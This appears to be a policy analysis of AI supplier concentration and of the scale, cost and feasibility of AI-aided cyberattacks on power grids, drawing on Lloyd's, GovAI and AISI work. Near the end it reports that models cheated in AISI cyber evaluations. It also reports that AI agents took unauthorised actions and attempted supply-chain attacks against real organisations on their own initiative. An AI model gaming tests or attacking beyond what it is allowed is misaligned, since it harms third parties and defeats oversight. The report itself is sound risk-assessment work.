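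Such tests take staff time and can cause the disruption they are meant to prevent. They also don't show much about capacity, since a second supplier that can serve one customer on a quiet day may not be able to serve all of them in a crisis. A rule could reduce the risk of disruption by starting with services that can tolerate some delay, but only the suppliers or their regulators can do much about capacity.

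Industry prefers a gentler approach. Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes financial services AI adoption plan* (2026) describes a proposed voluntary, industry-led scheme to check outside AI suppliers, which would save small firms the cost of examining each supplier themselves. But a certificate shows only that a supplier met a standard at the time of the check, and it doesn't provide customers with an alternative if the supplier fails.

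Competition policy would try to give customers more suppliers to choose from. The Treasury's plan also calls for greater diversity of supply and more domestic capability, according to the law firm CMS. In a November 2026 paper, techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, makes the related argument that sovereignty depends on control and choice, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. More choice of suppliers would help most against high prices and political pressure.

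It would help less against outages. New model developers would probably rent the same clouds and buy the same chips, and smaller ones might be easier to hack. OpenAI's falling share among large banks also suggests that the model market is becoming less concentrated without intervention, so a regulator might do more good by making clouds easier to leave.

ARI wants the United States to name AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency, shared warnings about threats and national security standards. That would cover customers outside finance. But water is already a critical sector, and hackers still found water system controllers open to the internet, so the label achieves little without money and enforceable standards. ARI does ask Congress to create a power to set minimum security standards.

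The most ambitious proposal is for governments to own the computers. The British government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services, and Amazon and Microsoft may supply as much as 80% of them, although Onwurah says officials do not know the exact figure. Public ownership would make it much harder for a foreign government to switch off British services. Onwurah thinks Britain probably cannot build a rival to the American companies alone and should work with France and Germany.

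Public data centres would still need foreign chips, and the fire in Daejeon showed that a state can run its computers badly. The centres would also need sites, and the Scottish government voted in September 2026 to pause new very large data centres, which put 24 projects on hold.

A smaller version may be more practical. A government could keep enough computers to run downloadable models for hospitals, utilities and ministries in an emergency, and lend them to researchers the rest of the time. The researchers would have to stop using them at short notice. Each hospital, utility and ministry would have to connect its systems and test them beforehand, or the government would be paying for another backup that might not work.

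## How bad could an attack on a power grid be?

How much a country should spend on backups depends on how bad a failure could be. For power grids, there is little experience to judge from. The best-known blackout caused by hackers, in Ukraine in 2015, ended within about six hours, and the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, as McDonnell (2026) notes in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*. Estimates of the worst case therefore come from invented scenarios and models. Three of these estimates differ widely, largely because they were made to answer different questions.

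### Three estimates

*Business Blackout* (2015) describes a hypothetical cyber attack on the power grid in the north-eastern United States. Researchers at the University of Cambridge developed it for Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which wanted to know what claims insurers might face. In the scenario, a small team of hired programmers gets malicious software into more than 100 power-station control rooms. Protective equipment prevents damage at 57% of them, but at the others the attackers wreck 50 generators on a July day. Other generators disconnect to avoid damage, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. lose power.

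About half the area has electricity again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Much of the delay occurs because power companies hesitate to reconnect their generators while nobody knows what destroyed the others.

This version costs the American economy $243 billion. The cost rises to $544 billion if restoring power takes three weeks instead of two, and to $1,024 billion if the attackers wreck 100 generators and restoration takes four weeks. These totals are lost output over five years, assuming that during the outage the affected area exports nothing and its consumption and labour productivity halve. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technically possible, and stressed that it was not a prediction.

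*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, works backwards from a loss of $100 billion to estimate how large a blackout would cause it and what the attackers would need. The report estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyber attack on a grid.

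*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the expected damage from cyber attacks. Its nine models cover different attacks, including AI-aided attacks that disrupt a small or a large utility. Each model multiplies four numbers: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. If five groups each tried twice a year, succeeded 10% of the time and did $50 million of damage per success, the expected damage would be $50 million a year. If AI raised each of the four numbers by a fifth, the expected damage would roughly double.

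To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two standard hacking tests. The experts did this for one attack. For the others, language models acting as experts gave the estimates, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. In seven of the nine cases, the AI of the time increased the expected damage, and an AI that could reliably pass every task in the tests increased it much more. AI has improved so much since 2025 that the second result is probably the better guide to the present. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

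| | Lloyd's | GovAI | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What would a given attack cost? | What would a $100 billion attack take? | How much does AI add to expected yearly damage? |
| Method | Expert scenario and economic model | Analysis of two routes to a blackout | Expert and AI estimates, combined by simulation |
| Targets | More than 100 control rooms of different companies | Dozens to hundreds of sites | A single utility, small or large |
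| Result | $243 billion to $1,024 billion | 100 million people without power for a week | More damage in seven of nine kinds of attack |
| Main weakness | Assumes that the attack works | Judges the difficulty of something nobody has done | Most of the estimates come from language models |

### What an hour without power costs

The GovAI blackout would leave 100 million people without power for a week (168 hours), or 16.8 billion person-hours, so a loss of $100 billion is about $6 per person-hour. In Ukraine in 2015, about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The GovAI blackout is about 12,000 times larger, but a customer is often a whole household, so counting people might reduce the gap to about 5,000 times.

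The $6 figure also roughly matches the immediate cost in the older Lloyd's estimate. In the mildest Lloyd's version, people in the affected area are without power for 3.78 days on average, or 8.4 billion person-hours in total. Businesses directly lose $61 billion in sales, about $7 per person-hour. The full loss of $243 billion is $29 per person-hour. The middle version costs over five times as much as the GovAI blackout, though it has nearly the same number of person-hours, 18 billion. The difference probably lies in how much later damage each estimate counts, as suppliers lose orders and customers go elsewhere. Neither estimate includes the cost of the deaths that a long summer blackout would cause.

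At $6 an hour, it is possible to compare attacks of different sizes.

| Loss | If the outage lasts a day | If it lasts a week | Compared with Ukraine in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7 million people | 1 million people | About 120 times larger |
| $10 billion | 70 million people | 10 million people | About 1,200 times larger |
| $100 billion | 700 million people | 100 million people | About 12,000 times larger |

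The United States has about 340 million people, so a one-day blackout of the entire country would cause well under $100 billion in damage. To reach $100 billion, an attacker would have to keep the power off for days while thousands of engineers worked to restore it.

The flat price of $6 is a simplification. Lloyd's cites research that ordinary power interruptions cost the American economy about $96 billion a year, two-thirds of it from interruptions of five minutes or less. An outage does much of its harm at the start, when machines stop and computers crash, so a short blackout may cost more per hour than a long one. An attack that cut power to many cities for an afternoon could therefore do more damage than the table shows.

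### Why no single skill is the obstacle

Some AI developers test new models for particular dangerous skills and add safeguards when a model has one. This works best if every route to a disaster passes through one difficult step that few people can manage. GovAI examined two ways attackers could cause a $100 billion blackout: physically damaging essential grid equipment, or setting off a cascading failure and then stopping operators from restoring power. It found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. Attackers appear to be limited by their capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

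Improving one skill would not help attackers much. Suppose an attack on a site involves five tasks, such as getting in, learning how the site works and staying unnoticed, and a team succeeds at each task 90% of the time. The team would succeed at 59% of sites, so it would have to attack about 85 to disable 50. An AI tool that made one task certain to succeed would reduce the number of sites it has to attack to about 76, while a tool that raised the success rate of all five tasks to 98% would reduce it to about 55.

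Labour is a bigger obstacle. If five people need three months to prepare for one site, preparing for 85 sites would take more than 100 person-years. The attackers must also keep the first break-in hidden until they are ready at the last site, and know enough about the grid to choose sites whose loss will bring down the rest. In Poland, attackers struck 30 wind and solar farms in one day because they could repeat one simple method, but it did not cut off the power.

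According to GovAI, an AI that let unskilled people carry out a $100 billion attack on the grid would have to be very good at running large and varied projects, and would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to launch such an attack, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the danger from them. GovAI therefore considers the scenario a poor basis for costly safeguards designed specifically for it.

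This is advice on what to test for, and it offers a grid operator only limited comfort. It assumes that developers will respond to the other, more serious risks in time, and the blackout could still happen if they don't.

### The case for a $10 billion threshold

GovAI thinks that attacks causing $10 billion in losses are qualitatively easier and may be a more useful threshold for deciding when a model needs safeguards. Judging by the table, one reason may be that an attacker could cause a loss of that size by blacking out 70 million people for a day, which would require setting off a cascade but not sustaining it.

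Blackouts have come fairly close to this scale without any attacker. About 55 million people live in mainland Spain and Portugal. If all of them had been without power for the 16 hours Spain took to recover in April 2025, the total would have been 0.9 billion person-hours, about half that of the $10 billion blackout and a nineteenth that of the $100 billion one. The true figure was lower because many areas got power back sooner. An attacker might need to cause only a small disturbance if a grid were already in the state Spain's was in that morning, but catching a grid in that state would take luck or patience.

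Experts who worry about a major attack tend to imagine something smaller than a national blackout. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, listed utilities, communications, healthcare and logistics as possible targets in Axios' *The Big One* (2026). He expected an attack on a few specific targets in one of these fields, not all of them at once.

Some lawmakers have set an even lower threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a benchmark of $1 billion in damage from legislation and examines which restrictions on the release of a very capable model would keep the extra harm below it. In a calculation similar to Murray and colleagues', it multiplies the number of attacks before AI, the percentage that AI adds, the chance that an added attack succeeds and the harm from each success. According to the paper, the volume of attacks may also come to depend on what AI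 can do rather than on how many attackers there are. If so, adding a percentage to past attacks will underestimate the harm.

These thresholds measure different things. A $100 billion blackout once in 100 years has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, while Murray and colleagues cite estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars a year for ordinary cyber crime. A model of expected yearly damage will therefore rank fraud and ransomware above such a blackout. That is reasonable if harm is proportional to the number of people affected. But harm probably grows faster than that in a wide blackout, in which case the average understates the event that a country would find hardest to survive.

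### Tests on simulated company and industrial networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how well they can carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish. Its two main simulations are a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate simulation in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten. Neither model had finished the industrial simulation at that point, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, Mythos Preview completed the corporate simulation in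 six of ten attempts and became the first model to finish the industrial one, succeeding in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A 30% success rate against 100 industrial sites would give an attacker about 30 of them, which is in the range of "dozens" that GovAI considers necessary, but there are good reasons to doubt that the test result would carry over to a real attack. The models began with access to the network and explicit instructions. Each attempt involved one network, so the tests did not measure whether a model could prepare attacks on 100 sites and carry them all out at the same moment. Staff at a real utility may notice an intruder and remove it, and a failed attempt can alert them and neighbouring utilities. The tests used a simulated controller, so they also do not show how a real grid would respond, and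 operators and automatic protection can limit the effect even of a successful attack.

The scores have other weaknesses, which could make them too high or too low. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a score may partly reflect shortcuts that would not exist outside the test. It also found that models do better when testers allow them more computing power, so a test with a tight limit may understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

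AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, put the doubling time for software tasks at about 4.2 months. If hacking tasks have kept to a similar pace, models in December 2026 can complete hacking tasks about three times as long as they could in May.

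In July AISI reported that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By that measure, a person with suitable hardware might already be able to run a model similar to the one that first completed the industrial simulation.

### Does AI make a large attack easier to coordinate?

So far, AI has helped most with the early tasks, such as breaking in and writing scripts. Because agents can work on many targets in parallel, they could replace the 100 person-years in the example with a small team and a large computing bill. GovAI considers that labor the binding limit, so its conclusion depends heavily on how soon AI can manage such a project from start to finish.

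Some of the work is harder to speed up. Attackers need accurate knowledge of each site, which may exist only in an engineer's drawings or on a label inside a cabinet. They cannot rehearse on the real grid without revealing themselves, and a mistake that causes a fault at one substation may lead operators across a region to look for intruders. An AI agent that is wrong one time in ten is useful for stealing data, because the attacker can try another company, but it is much less useful for an attack in which 50 things must go right on the same afternoon.

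AI also helps defenders with the same tasks. AISI had several models search its own cloud systems for unsafe settings over two weeks, and it found and fixed several real problems. A utility with default passwords on its controllers would benefit more from such a search than from almost any other use of AI. But small utilities may not run one, since they have already skipped cheap precautions that did not need AI.

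### The sceptical view of cyber war

People have predicted a crippling cyber attack for decades, but actual attacks have been much milder. UC Santa Cruz (2024) describes the blackouts that the Industroyer malware caused in Ukraine as far less serious than the collapse of a whole grid. The smaller Polish heat plant also recovered quickly.

The strongest evidence for the sceptics is the war in Ukraine, because Russia had little reason to hold back. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) concludes that the cyber attacks Russia launched at the start of its 2022 invasion were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered from them quickly. Missiles and drones did far more damage. By late 2022 they had brought the Ukrainian grid close to collapse, mainly by destroying substations and their large transformers, which are hard to replace. This evidence is weaker for peacetime, because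 a country already firing missiles has less need to hack a substation.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, as summarised by Bahrami and colleagues, argues that speed, intensity and control work against one another in a cyber attack, so a gain in one usually reduces the others. A severe attack on many sites takes a long time to prepare, and an attacker who hurries will probably do less damage or lose control of the effects. A week-long blackout needs both intensity and control, so it would take a long time to prepare, giving defenders more chances to discover it. A routine update or a replaced controller can also make a cyber weapon useless after months of work, so a military cannot store one and trust it to work later.

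Bahrami and colleagues do not think the pattern will last. They argue that these limits exist because human attackers can study only so many targets and write only so much code, and that AI removes these limits. They compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If crews can restore 10 substations a day, they can keep up with attackers who disable 8 a day. But if attackers disable 12, the number out of service grows by two every day, and the damage becomes permanent for the region as a whole even though it is temporary at each site.

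The comparison is useful, but it leaves out how defenders adapt. Once crews have restored a substation, they can disconnect it from the network and operate it by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. The attackers then cannot take it over again, so they can reach fewer sites each day. Running the grid this way would be slow and expensive, and it would need more trained staff than many companies now employ. The evidence for the faster attacks is also indirect, since it comes from test scores and from campaigns that mostly did not aim at physical damage. The two lead authors work for companies that develop AI attack tools or sell security, and they count the Caracas blackout as a cyber effect, although the public evidence does not settle whether it was one.

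The Lloyd's scenario gives a better reason to doubt the sceptics. Its blackout lasts because companies do not know whether it is safe to reconnect. An attack that did modest damage but left operators unsure which equipment to trust could keep the power off much longer than the repairs took. An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, compared AI cyber attacks to earthquakes, which are large and impossible to prevent entirely but "likely recoverable if we prepare". Preparing for a blackout would include deciding what evidence an operator needs before turning a generator back on.

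### Deterrence between states

A state that cut off power to 100 million Americans for a week would have to expect retaliation, possibly with conventional weapons. GovAI judges that the threat of retaliation and the fear of escalation significantly constrain states outside active conflict. This is a large part of its argument that better AI might not greatly increase the danger from the most capable states.

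Deterrence works less well against smaller attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggested that a state might disrupt the American grid to undermine support for a president at a sensitive moment, or to distract Washington while it took military action elsewhere. Cutting power to a few cities for a day might serve either purpose, and would be less likely than a larger attack to provoke a war. This is another reason to take the $10 billion attack seriously.

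To retaliate, a government also has to know who attacked it. The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario are never positively identified, and Western governments took more than six months to formally blame a Russian agency for the Polish attacks. A state might gamble on such uncertainty, but if it caused a week-long national blackout, it could hardly count on the US government to wait for proof.

Cyber weapons are poor deterrents. A country that reveals how it could turn off a rival's grid gives the rival a chance to fix the weakness, whereas parading missiles doesn't make them less dangerous. Bahrami and colleagues call this the signalling paradox. It encourages states to hide what they can do, so outsiders have difficulty telling restraint from inability. For example, hackers suspected of working for Iran hit small American water systems in 2026, while Iran was in open conflict with the United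 States, and they may have chosen not to do worse or been unable to.

Deterrence does not apply to a group with no territory and little to lose. Such groups have lacked the people and skills for a large attack, so a loosening of GovAI's limit would matter most for them.

### Many separate operators or one shared supplier

All three estimates assume that attackers target operators directly. In the Lloyd's scenario, one piece of software spreads through the control rooms of many companies and wrecks 50 generators, because about 10% of generators share a weakness. If 20% shared it, the number would double to 100. GovAI's limit comes from attackers having to deal with dozens to hundreds of targets. Murray and colleagues consider one utility at a time. At $6 per person per hour, even a utility with 5 million customers, counting one person per customer, would have to stay dark for two weeks to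 cause a loss of $10 billion.

An attack of this kind is laborious because the American grid is divided among some 3,300 utilities. Breaking into a supplier that utilities share, such as a maintenance company or an AI service, could save the attacker some of that work. In the example with five tasks, one break-in at the supplier might replace 85.

The intruder would still have to do the other tasks. These include learning how each site works, because generators and substations vary much more than office computers. Small sites can be similar, though, as the Polish farms were.

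AI agents have already tried to attack through suppliers on their own initiative. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its investigation examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with a product or service to reach its users. In later simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models. AISI did not report any effect on infrastructure, but a model that attempts these attacks without being told to could presumably also attempt them when instructed.

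A shared supplier also gives defenders one place to watch for attacks. In the Lloyd's scenario, several power companies notice unusual traffic, treat it as a fault and wipe the affected machines. They tell nobody because they fear revealing weaknesses and damaging their reputations. A supplier that saw the same traffic at 20 customers would be much more likely to recognise an attack, and could warn its other customers the same day. How far this would offset the easier access that a shared supplier gives attackers depends on whether the supplier monitors for unusual traffic and whether its contracts require it to tell anyone.
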